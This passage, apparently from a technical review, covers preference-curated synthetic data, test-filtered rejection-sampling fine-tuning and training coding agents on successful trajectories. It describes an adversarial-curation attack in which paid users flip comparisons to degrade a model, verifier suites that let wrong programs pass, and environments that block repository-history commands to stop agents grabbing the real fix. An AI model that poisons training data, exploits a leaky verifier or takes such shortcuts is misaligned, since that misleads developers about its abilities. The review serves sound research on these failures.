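A single r for all users is a strong assumption. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that selection with several different reward functions prevents collapse. The model settles on a mixture with several peaks, which matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for dividing gains between parties with different interests. In its experiments, variety fell quickly when one objective dominated, for instance when the selection weighted harmlessness too heavily.

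The number of candidates also matters when users disagree. Suppose half the users prefer the first style by 0.2 and the other half prefer the second by the same amount. With two candidates, the opposing choices cancel, so any chance imbalance between the styles persists. With many candidates, users who prefer the rarer style can usually find an example of it, and each style's share drifts back towards 50%.

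The paper presents varied preferences as a theoretically sound alternative to human oversight where human data is scarce. This claim is too strong for questions with a right answer. Varied preferences can protect variety, but combining them will not remove a mistake that every group of users likes.

### Malicious users

Some users may want the model to get worse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) describes a company that pays people to choose badly on a competitor's platform. A share m of the users follows a false reward instead of r. The lower bound on the next round's average of e^r then has two added terms. One is proportional to (1 − m) times the variance of e^r, as before, and the other to m times the covariance between e^r and the exponential of the false reward.

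If the covariance is positive or zero, the average still rises, so careless or eccentric users do no lasting harm as long as their choices broadly agree with everyone else's. If the covariance is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise and may fall or oscillate.

The strength of people's preferences matters as much as their number. In the example of the two styles, suppose malicious users always pick the less popular style when they see both. The favoured style's share then changes by

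p(1 − p) × [0.0997(1 − m) − m]

in each round, which is negative once m exceeds about 9%. A small, determined group can therefore reverse the outcome when the majority hardly cares.

Wei and Zhang tested a more sophisticated attack on CIFAR-10. They numbered the classes from 0 (planes) to 9 (trucks) and assumed that users prefer lower numbers. The attacker learns these preferences from its own customers. It then works out which comparisons to reverse to make the covariance as negative as possible, with a penalty for differences large enough to attract attention. In each round, the image generator produced 50,000 images, and a reward model trained on the comparisons helped select 25,000 of them for retraining.

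Without an attack, the generator produced more and more planes. When the researchers reversed a random 20% of the comparisons, it still produced a reasonable number of planes and cars, although results varied between runs. When the attacker chose which 20% to reverse, the generator produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes users liked least, and average reward fell steadily. The attack also worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

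Adding real photographs gave only partial protection, because it pulled the output towards the mixture of classes in the real data but did not restore what users wanted. This is consistent with the earlier example, where reference data keeps the model close to a fixed distribution but carries no information about which users are honest. The attack assumes that the attacker knows how many of its false choices will reach the training set, which a real competitor might not. Wei and Zhang point out that removing unusual choices, an obvious defence, could also remove the genuine preferences of minorities.

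### Models that train on one another's output

On the open web, one model's output can end up in another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unfiltered synthetic data and answers chosen by users. The synthetic data can come from either model. The paper defines a model's alignment as the average reward its own users would give its answers on a chosen set of test inputs.

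The two models settle into a unique stable state if both use enough real data in each round. The proof requires loss functions with a single minimum and gradients that change smoothly, and large neural networks do not satisfy the first condition. Zhang and colleagues then find that alignment at the stable state can get worse if a developer increases the share of user-chosen data for one of the two models. The same change improves alignment for a model that trains only on its own output and whose users reward what the test measures.

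Feedback through a second model can reduce a trait that users want, even when each of their choices raises it. Suppose that users' choices raise the wanted trait by 1 in each round but also lower a side trait by 1. On its own, the model ends up with more of the wanted trait. Now suppose a second model trains on the first one's output and passes 80% of the change in the side trait back to it, and that this change also reduces the wanted trait by half as much. The side trait settles at −5, because −5 = −1 + 0.8 × (−5), and the wanted trait settles at 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5.

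Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a caption writer and an image generator. They correctly report that more user-chosen data has a negative effect at the fixed point, but repeated training would never reach that point. With their numbers, each pass through both models multiplies one combination of traits by about −1.6, so any deviation from the fixed point grows. Their experiments are better evidence. In a simulation with simple statistical models and strong coupling, giving the first model more user-chosen data lowered the second model's alignment, while the first model still improved.

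They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who prefer warm colours and one for users who prefer cool colours. Half of each training set consisted of real images and half of chosen images. They then added 2,000 chosen images to the warm model's 8,000 training examples, which raised the chosen share from 50% to 60%. This improved the warm model's alignment when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but worsened it in a setting where that share was higher.

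This result is less paradoxical than the paper's title suggests, because some of the added images came from the cool model and were chosen by its users, who want the opposite. When a developer collects popular AI answers from the web, the votes are useful only if the voters wanted the same thing as the developer's own users.

A final experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. One summarised long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on the other's data. By its own measure of reward, each model improved on the other's kind of input but hardly changed on the kind it was meant for, so choices made on one task carried over poorly to the other.

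### Users whose tastes follow the model

The models so far treat r as fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' taste as a list of numbers w and each answer by a list of features of the same length. An answer's reward is higher the more closely its features match w. After each round, taste moves towards the average features of the new model's output:

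new w = (1 − β) × old w + β × (average features of the output)

In this formula β is the speed at which tastes change.

If the developer trains only on users' picks, any answer can be a stable end point, where the model produces only that answer and users want only that answer. An answer with a large enough initial lead will reach that point. Wei and colleagues' theorem requires much more than the slight initial advantage they describe as enough for an answer to win eventually. If the answers have no features in common, the leading answer must start with more than 87.5% of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it.

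Their experiments cover more realistic starting points. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes initially made up about 10% of an image generator's output. When users initially wanted planes, planes made up over 95% of the output after 20 rounds, and when they initially wanted cats, the generator produced mainly cats. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, behaved the same way on four categories of news. When users initially wanted sports, sports made up over 90% of its output after ten rounds.

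These experiments show that strong initial preferences lock in, but they are weak evidence that changing tastes are the cause. The main runs set β at 0.01, so tastes hardly changed, and Ferbach and colleagues' theory with fixed tastes predicts the same takeover. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, planes took over more slowly. Users first grew fonder of the other classes, which still made up most of what they saw, and shifted back toward planes only as planes became common. The simulated users were also very decisive, and when their preferences were a fifth as strong, the classes stayed close to balanced throughout.

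With enough reference data, the model and the users' tastes settle into the same state wherever they start. Training with 90% real photographs kept the classes almost equal in both the plane and the cat runs. At the preference strength in these runs, the proof applies only when synthetic data makes up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, so the stability at 10% synthetic data is an experimental finding. With half the data real, planes still rose to about 50%, five times their share in the reference data. The same proportion kept the favoured style at 52.5% in the earlier example, where users' preferences were much weaker, so no single share of reference data is safe for every product.

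A developer can also choose reference data to counteract the users' preference. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay at or above 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of them cost more to collect. Their method selected reference data almost entirely from those four classes.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost (arbitrary units) | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
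|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Mostly the four protected classes | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The selected data and a balanced set both met the target, but the selected data cost a third less. The method did less well on text. The aim was to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output, and the method reached 14%, at a higher cost than balanced data, which gave 12%. The theory assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, but GPT-2 did not, even when all of that data was real.

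### Whether this is a fault

One objection is that the loop does what preference learning is supposed to do. Its mathematics is almost the same as that of RLHF, which developers use because people find the resulting models more helpful. If two explanations are equally correct and users prefer one style, a model that uses that style more often serves them better. On this view, losing the other style is a matter of taste, and reference data only keeps the model from fully matching what people want.

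That defence is good if r measures everything that matters, but weaker if some users want the style that disappears, or if the people choosing differ from the people the model will serve. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, one widely used set of image ratings came from raters who were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *The Alignment Game* (2025) treats repeated selection as a kind of voting between a model's owner and the public, which makes explicit that when preferences conflict, someone's must prevail.

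A more serious objection is that r may reward something other than truth. None of the theorems requires the favoured answer to be correct. Suppose the two styles in the earlier example were a confident mistake and a hesitant correct answer, and r were 0.2 higher for the mistake. The share of mistakes would rise from 50% to 73% in ten rounds, and average r would increase in every round while accuracy fell.

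Accuracy can fall for a long time even if users value truth. Suppose being correct adds 0.1 to r, sounding confident adds 0.3, and the first model is usually hesitant when it is right and confident when it is wrong. If users pick from many candidates each time, the shares change as follows.

| Kind of answer | r | Start | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.4 | 5% | 24% | 51% | 74% |
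| Wrong and confident | 0.3 | 35% | 62% | 48% | 26% |
| Correct and hesitant | 0.1 | 55% | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| All correct answers | | 60% | 37% | 52% | 74% |

The best answers eventually become the most common, because they have both of the qualities that users like. But confident mistakes spread first, and accuracy is still below its starting point after 20 rounds. These numbers are invented, and how far real users favour confident or agreeable mistakes has to be measured. It will depend on whether users can check answers in the subject.

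The same arithmetic shows how much a verifier could help. The filter from the earlier examples accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If it screens the candidates before users choose among many of them, users would have to pick a wrong answer over a right one more than 90% of the time to cancel its effect. But if a wrong answer always passes the filter, whether it spreads depends only on how much users like it.

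## Experiments that keep only answers passing a test

Tests are a natural filter for rejection-sampling fine-tuning because their results don't depend on what users think of an answer. For mathematics, the test usually compares the answer with a known one. For code, a program runs a set of checks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm.

Comparing final answers takes more than matching text, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Developers usually ask the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that algebra software can compare it with the known answer. This checks only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out still passes.

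### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this recipe to teach reasoning to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They started with 9,741 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with answers but no explanations. They showed the model ten worked examples, had it write reasoning and an answer for every question, and kept the reasoning that led to the right choice. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on that reasoning, had the new model try all the questions again, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising.

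For questions the model missed, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct choice, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training on that reasoning. The final model answered 72.5% of held-out questions correctly, 12.5 points more than GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Checking only the final answer was a crude filter, because each question had five options and reasoning with no bearing on the answer would pass about one time in five.

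*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied the recipe to mathematics and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The method keeps several correct solutions to the same problem if their calculations differ. In one of the paper's examples, every kept solution reaches 10, but some take two steps and others use a single equation. The model therefore trains on more than one way to solve a problem, which a data set with one human solution per problem cannot offer.

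*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large-scale use of this method. Partway through training, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. The paper lists 395,285 examples for mathematics, 211,129 for code, and roughly 10,000 each for science and logic. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and similar tasks.

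Fixed rules checked answers that had a definite form. For other answers, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the candidate agreed with the reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, because it was hard to read.

The official tests for programming contests were not public, so DeepSeek made its own for 5,151 problems from the site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. A model wrote programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then ran past contest submissions, already known to be correct or incorrect, against the candidate tests. It dropped tests that gave wrong results for correct submissions and selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect ones.

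### What the execution filter adds

DeepSeek combined the filter with two stages of reinforcement learning, so the quality of the finished model is weak evidence of the filter's own effect. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) measured that effect directly. The researchers used one model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, throughout. It listed the programming concepts in existing Python functions, created new tasks from those concepts, and wrote several solutions to each task, along with tests. The researchers ran the tests in a sandbox and randomly picked one passing solution per task.

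They then varied only the rule for picking solutions and scored each fine-tuned model on HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval benchmark with many more tests.

| Solutions used for training | Number | Share passing their own tests | HumanEval+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | n/a | 45.7% |
| Random | 27,700 | 24% | 61.6% |
| Random | 15,600 | 24% | 61.6% |
| Failing only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% |
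| Passing only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% |

Passing solutions beat random ones by 3.6 points on HumanEval+, and nearly doubling the number of random solutions did not close the gap. The difference is six of 164 problems, which is weak evidence from one benchmark. The three groups ranked in the order expected if correctness matters.

More surprisingly, training on failing solutions still raised the score by 12 points. The model had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, and even a program with a bug shows how to answer a request with code. Some of the failing programs may also have been correct, since the same model wrote the tests. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from training on examples of answering requests with code, and a smaller part from selecting the ones that passed.

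With all 74,000 passing solutions, the HumanEval+ score reached 67.1%. The same model fine-tuned on OctoPack, a carefully filtered set of code changes that programmers had saved on GitHub, scored 50.6%. The gap was much smaller on other benchmarks, at 65.2% against 63.2% on the short Python tasks of MBPP+ and 39.1% against 38.2% on data-science problems. HumanEval+ asks for a complete function from a description, which is closer to the tasks that Wei and colleagues generated than to OctoPack, where the instruction is a programmer's note about a change. This probably explains part of the large gap. The comparison shows that tested synthetic examples can be more useful than human code collected for another purpose, but it doesn't test them against human answers to the same tasks.

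### Wrong programs that pass and right programs that fail

A test suite can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose the task is "Write a function that returns the two largest numbers in a list", and the only test is this:

```python
assert two_largest([3, 9, 4]) == [9, 4]
```

The following program passes:

```python
def two_largest(numbers):
    first = second = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > first:
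            first, second = n, first
        elif n > second:
            second = n
    return [first, second]
```

It is wrong because it starts from zero. Given the list [−5, −2, −7], it returns [0, 0], but 0 is not in the list. A second test with negative numbers would catch the error.

This program fails:

```python
def two_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2:]
```

The program returns [4, 9], which contains the right numbers in ascending order. The task did not specify an order, so the answer is correct and the test is too strict. More tests of the same sort would also reject the program. Stating the order in the task or writing a test that accepts any order would fix the problem.

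Both mistakes are common in real training data. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks from GitHub. Each task gives a model a bug report, and the model's repair counts only if it passes hidden tests from the original project. Two AI models looked for suspicious tests, and the researchers counted an error only if running code reproduced it.

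Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected at least one reasonable repair. In one task, the test relied on a private function and a private option that did not appear in the bug report. The 55% is a share of tasks, and the share of correct repairs that the tests reject could be much lower.

The audit also found that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct repairs that passed were wrong. One, for the data-analysis library pandas, passed every original test but ignored a setting that users can choose. The auditors could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. If each distinct repair counts once, the precision of the kept set was therefore between 37% and 74%. These repairs came from tasks that had already been checked for over-strict tests, so that check had not kept wrong repairs from passing.

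*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of two other public code collections, where 25% to 28.5% of the examined tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

When models write the tests, correct answers tend to be rejected for whole tasks at once. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write checking programs for 222 tasks. In each of nine set-ups, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrongly rejected answers came from checkers that rejected every answer. A developer can easily find such checkers by running each one on an answer known to be right. Without that step, the affected tasks drop out of the training data and look as though they were too hard for the model.

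Zhang and colleagues found this confusion in SWE-Gym. In their sample of the original tasks, a test rejected correct repairs in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence with the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

### What test errors cost in training

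To measure how much these errors hurt training, Zhang and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on 512 tasks from the original collection, and separately on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Averaged over three runs, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Replacing the never-solved tasks in the original set with ones the model sometimes solved gave no such gain. Removing never-solved tasks saves computing time, but the model still learns the wrong things from other flawed tasks.

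Adding tests to catch wrong repairs did not detectably change the held-out scores. The new tests caught only a quarter of the known wrong repairs, so the experiment cannot show that wrong repairs are harmless.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* made a larger change to the tests. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a separate set of about a hundred. The model trained on the larger set ended only 0.2 points ahead, and the analysis ruled out an advantage above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The original tests inflated the score during training by more than 8 points, so they overstated progress even though the finished models were almost equally good. The run was short, the models were small, and the wrong programs looked like honest attempts with bugs.

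A verifier's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern that the model can learn. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic false accepts could stall or collapse training, while systematic false rejections mostly delayed it. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. If the verifier had instead rejected every answer on one subject, the model could not have avoided the error and would have learned nothing about that subject.

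These three studies used reinforcement learning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead trains on a fixed set, so a model has less chance to adapt to a verifier's mistakes within one round.

### The verification ceiling

A model's ability limits the tests it can write. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call this limit the verification ceiling in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. If a model writes both the solutions and the tests, a correct but unusual program may fail because the tests don't allow for its approach. Filtering affects difficult problems most, because the model is more likely to get their tests wrong. The remaining data is therefore easier and more uniform than what the model can produce.

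The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each training set combined 70,000 synthetic examples with 70,000 existing contest problems and a small amount of other material. DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the synthetic tasks, solutions and tests. A solution s to a problem entered the training set if

(number of tests that s passes) / (number of tests) ≥ τ

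The usual choice is τ = 1, meaning that a solution must pass every test.

Better tests produced better models. A model wrote the basic tests given only the problem. For a second set, it also received a solution and the existing tests, and looked for unusual inputs and untested logic. These tests raised the average benchmark score by 3 points. For a third set, the model received several solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail. These tests added another point.

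Adding a second test raised the score by 3 points, but the score fell with three or four tests. The kept set contained fewer hard problems as the number of tests grew.

For example, suppose the model's tests wrongly reject a correct solution 5% of the time on easy problems and 20% of the time on hard ones, and that the tests err independently. One test keeps 95% of the correct solutions to easy problems and 80% of those to hard ones. Four tests keep 81% and 41%. If half of the correct solutions were initially to hard problems, that share falls to 46% after one test and 33% after four. Each added test catches some wrong programs, but the first two have already caught the obvious ones.

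To test the effect of difficulty, Gureja and colleagues built two training sets of equal size, one with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones, and the other with the reverse. They accepted solutions that passed 60% of their tests, because a stricter rule would have left too few hard problems. Training on the harder set produced scores 6 points higher on average, a larger gain than from any of their changes to the tests. The difficulty labels are approximate because a model assigned them.

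In most of the programming languages tested, lowering τ to between 0.6 and 0.8 gave better results than requiring a perfect score. The benefit depended on the quality of the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, a threshold of 0.7 improved the score by about a point with the second kind of test but lowered it by half a point with the basic ones. When good tests cover many aspects of a program, a single failure may well be due to a faulty test, whereas a program that fails even one weak test is probably broken.

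The researchers also replaced the tests with two commercial models, which selected the solutions they judged correct. Models trained on these solutions did about as well as those trained on solutions selected by the second kind of test, although only about a third of the selected data overlapped. A judge model and a test suite seem to identify different correct programs, so using both could give a developer more varied training data.

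Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, lowered them by 1 point in Python and hardly changed them in JavaScript.

Human programmers then reviewed 300 Python solutions, of which the basic tests had accepted 200 and rejected 100. They judged only 21% of the test sets both correct and complete, and more than half correct but incomplete. Of the rejected solutions, 49% passed tests that junior experts wrote. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered only the weakest kind of test, but many data sets rely on that kind.

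Correctness still matters. In their cleanest experiment, Gureja and colleagues took 41,000 problems for which they had both a solution that did well on its tests and one that did badly. The better solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the worse ones 5%. Training on the better solutions led to scores 3 points higher than training on the worse solutions to the same problems. The researchers also recommend keeping varied correct solutions to each problem. That advice fits their evidence about what strict filters discard, though this experiment did not vary how many different good solutions each problem had.

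### Experiments in which filtering did not help

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments to find the best way to build a data set for reasoning models. To test ways of filtering answers, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. The baseline used 31,600 answers chosen at random. The results for mathematics problems were as follows.

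| Answers used for training | Average score on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6% |
| Random half | 64.8% |
| Shortest answers | 63.7% |
| Answers in English only | 63.1% |
| Answers a GPT model judged correct | 61.4% |

Training on answers checked for correctness gave a score 3.4 points lower than training on answers chosen at random, and each score has a standard error of about one point. For code and science, some filters did slightly better than keeping a random half of the answers, but none clearly beat using all of them. Guha and colleagues released 1.2 million examples without filtering the answers. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these examples was the best of its size trained on open data at the time, scoring 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

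Other studies found that solutions with wrong final answers can be useful training data. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 reasoning traces (records of a model's step-by-step work) with training on only the 421 that ended in a correct answer. The full set led to a score of 50.0% on AIME 2025, and the correct traces alone led to 43.3%. On HMMT, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. AIME has 30 problems, so the difference there is only two problems. The filter also removed more than half of the data, including most of the long attempts at difficult problems.

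*Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned models on a stronger model's reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers, and found that these traces could improve reasoning more than correct solutions written by people. Its explanation is that model-written text is easier to learn from because it resembles what the student model would write, and that a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps.

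In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student learned from the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. It scored 50.0% after training on all the traces, 53.5% after training on only the correct ones, and 50.3% after training on only the incorrect ones. Keeping only correct traces helped, but incorrect traces alone worked about as well as the full set. For another student, they worked better than the full set, with a score of 43.8% compared with 30.7%.

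These results conflict less than they seem to with the gains from filtering. A filter can change the share of answers that are right, the problems they cover, and the amount of data left. Gureja and colleagues' comparison on identical problems changed only the share of right answers, which gained 3 points. The *Hint Tuning* comparison changed all three, and the losses from changed coverage and less data outweighed the gain from correctness.

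Suppose a teacher is right on 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a data set has equal numbers of its answers to each. Keeping only the correct answers raises accuracy from 78% to 100%, but lowers the share of answers to hard problems from 50% to 39%. Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of hard problems depends on how much the student can learn from the failed attempts. A developer can avoid this loss by generating more candidates for hard problems and capping the number of correct answers kept for each problem, as long as the teacher solves the hard ones at least occasionally.

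The benefit of filtering also depends on the quality of the unfiltered answers. In *SelfCodeAlign*, only about a quarter of the solutions passed their tests, so the filter had a lot to remove. A strong teacher makes fewer mistakes, so filtering its answers can bring little benefit while still discarding good ones by accident. *OpenThoughts* filtered its mathematics answers using a model's judgment, which is less reliable than comparison with a known answer.

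Whether failed answers are useful also depends on the purpose of the training. Most of these studies taught a general model to reason at length, and a failed attempt can show how to divide up a problem or check a result. A user who wants a working program, however, has no use for one that almost works. The results justify keeping some failed reasoning in a small data set for teaching this kind of reasoning, but they do not justify repeated training on unchecked answers, which degraded the Gemma model in Amin and colleagues' experiments.

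### Learning from the step that went wrong

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) notes that methods that check only the final answer give a right answer the same reward whether its reasoning trace is correct or incorrect. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), small models fine-tuned on right answers with incorrect reasoning still answered well, although their own reasoning was poor. On one set of simple questions, more than 70% of responses combined a right answer with an incorrect trace. This may not matter to a developer who needs only the answer, unless the faulty steps lead to wrong answers on new questions.

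Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied that problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write math problems with solutions, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. Each fine-tuned model then attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept up to four different correct solutions per problem. Training on these worked as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the stronger models. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own correct solutions worked better than training on those from GPT-4 and Gemini, apparently because they were closer to what the model already tended to write.

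When the researchers kept the problems fixed and increased the number of self-written solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on school mathematics (GSM8K) it fell. They suspected the cause was irrelevant or mistaken steps that the final-answer check had let through. To test this, they inserted more such steps into solutions that still reached the correct answer. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had generated the originals.

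Failed solutions help to locate these steps. Let Q(i) be the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from step i of a solution. The value of that step, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its advantage, is

A(i) = Q(i) − Q(i − 1)

Suppose the model would succeed 80% of the time after step 1, 75% after step 2 and 5% after step 3. The third step has an advantage of −0.70, so it is almost certainly where the solution went wrong. The developer can estimate each success rate, Q, without anyone reading the steps, by having the model finish the solution several times from the end of that step and checking the final answers.

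Setlur and colleagues cut off failed solutions at the bad step and paired each fragment with a correct solution to the same problem. They trained a model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes one text in a pair more probable relative to the other. This worked as well as having eight times as many of the original synthetic problems and solutions, whereas training on correct solutions alone worked as well as having twice as many.

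Pairing whole correct solutions with whole failed ones brought no improvement. This pairing treats sound steps in a failed solution as mistakes and useless steps in a successful one as good. The failures became useful only after the researchers used extra computation to find which step caused them. They did this with the same final-answer check that a simple filter applies only once.

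## Experiments that train agents on their successful attempts

An agent that repairs software may take a hundred actions before a test can show whether the repair works. Judging every action takes a lot of work, so developers usually score only the final state and keep or discard the whole trajectory based on that score.

### Environments and trajectories

An environment is a setting where an agent's actions have effects that a program can check. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) build each environment from software for the agent to work on, an instruction and a verifier. They copy a public code repository as it stood just before its programmers made a known change. They usually use the programmers' own description of that change as the instruction.

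The verifier runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests came with the change, so the agent's copy of the repository lacks them. They fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has done its work. Pass-to-pass tests cover behavior that already worked and catch edits that break it. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test in both sets and 0 otherwise.

The agent writes some reasoning, issues a command and reads the output, repeating these steps until it submits its work or runs out of time. Fine-tuning on the record of these steps, called a trajectory, teaches the model to write the reasoning and the commands. The outputs stay in the trajectory as context, but the model is not trained to write them, because in real use the computer supplies them.

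*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary desktop work. Its agent sees screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard events. A model invents each task, such as sorting a spreadsheet and charting the result, and writes a program that checks the final state of the machine. A sandbox runs the program immediately and returns any errors for the model to fix. Another agent then attempts the task, and people inspect cases where the checking program and a reward model give different success rates. For a search agent such as EvolveSearch, the environment is the web and the check is usually a comparison with a known answer.

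### A repair from issue to passing test

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled data. The attempt comes from an evaluation, but training trajectories have the same form. The library's `swap_dims` function should return an altered version of a dataset and leave the original unchanged, but it sometimes changed the original too.

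At step 4 the agent listed every place in the code where `swap_dims` occurs. At step 8 it called up an outline of one file, which led it to a method named `to_index_variable` without reading the whole file. At step 22 it followed a helper function to its definition and found the cause. In simplified form, the faulty method was this:

```python
def to_index_variable(self):
    return self
```

The method handed back the original object, so any later change to the result also changed the original. Returning a copy avoids the problem:

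```python
def to_index_variable(self):
    return self.copy()
```

A fail-to-pass test for this bug would call `swap_dims` and then check that the original dataset is unchanged. The agent solved the task in 57 steps.

A second agent, running in the OpenHands framework, could find code only by searching for text. It spent four steps scrolling through the file to piece together one function and was still looking for the cause at step 40. It ran tests repeatedly between steps 54 and 81, and failed after 91 steps. If these had been training attempts, the filter would have kept all 57 steps of the first attempt and none of the second.

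The environment must also rule out shortcuts. Song and colleagues block two commands that display a repository's history, because the history can contain the real fix.

### 53,000 tasks in three harnesses

Zhang, Ou and colleagues collected 100,000 changes from 10,000 GitHub repositories. Half of the changes added more than 1,000 lines of code. They used 50,000 of the resulting tasks for fine-tuning. They also combined another 15,000 tasks in groups of five to make 3,000 very long tasks, each of which an agent completes only by passing the tests for all five parts.

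Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attempted these tasks and often needed hours to finish one. It worked in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass its commands to the computer. The researchers kept 40,820 successful trajectories: 14,159 from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw. Using several harnesses keeps the trained model from depending on the tools and conventions of one.

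If Kimi K3 tried each task once in each harness, about 26% of its attempts passed. The successes would then cover between 14,159 and 40,820 different tasks, depending on how often it solved the same task in several harnesses. Between 23% and 73% of the tasks would have produced no successes. Zhang, Ou and colleagues argue that a success also shows that the task is sound. A success rules out tests that no program could pass, but the tests may still be too weak.

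They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the kept trajectories and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores out of 100, all measured in Claude Code.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | Marathoner-9B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 43.8 | 77.5 | 86.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) | 27.3 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
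| NL2Repo (building whole repositories) | 17.9 | 34.7 | 48.9 |
| FrontierSWE (17 hard technical problems) | 10.2 | 26.4 | 79.8 |
| SWE-Marathon (20 very long tasks) | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |

Marathoner closed about four fifths of the gap to Kimi K3 on SWE-bench Verified but less than a quarter on FrontierSWE. A version without the long joined tasks, the varied harnesses or the special reward for useful late steps still reached 22.7 on FrontierSWE and 51.3 on Terminal-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning on successes and reinforcement learning therefore account for most of the gain. None of these comparisons includes a model also trained on failed attempts, so they do not measure the effect of filtering them out.

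### Choosing tasks by difficulty

Successful attempts at easy tasks can take up too much of a training set. In *SWE-Master*, two stronger models made 3 to 12 attempts at each of many software issues. They solved most issues either every time or never. Song and colleagues kept successful attempts only from issues that had both successes and failures. They also discarded attempts that were extremely long or contained malformed commands.

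A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the selected trajectories solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of all the successful trajectories. Neither set included issues that the stronger models never solved, since those issues produced no successful trajectories. The comparison therefore shows the effect of removing issues that the stronger models always solved, and suggests that those issues taught the model little.

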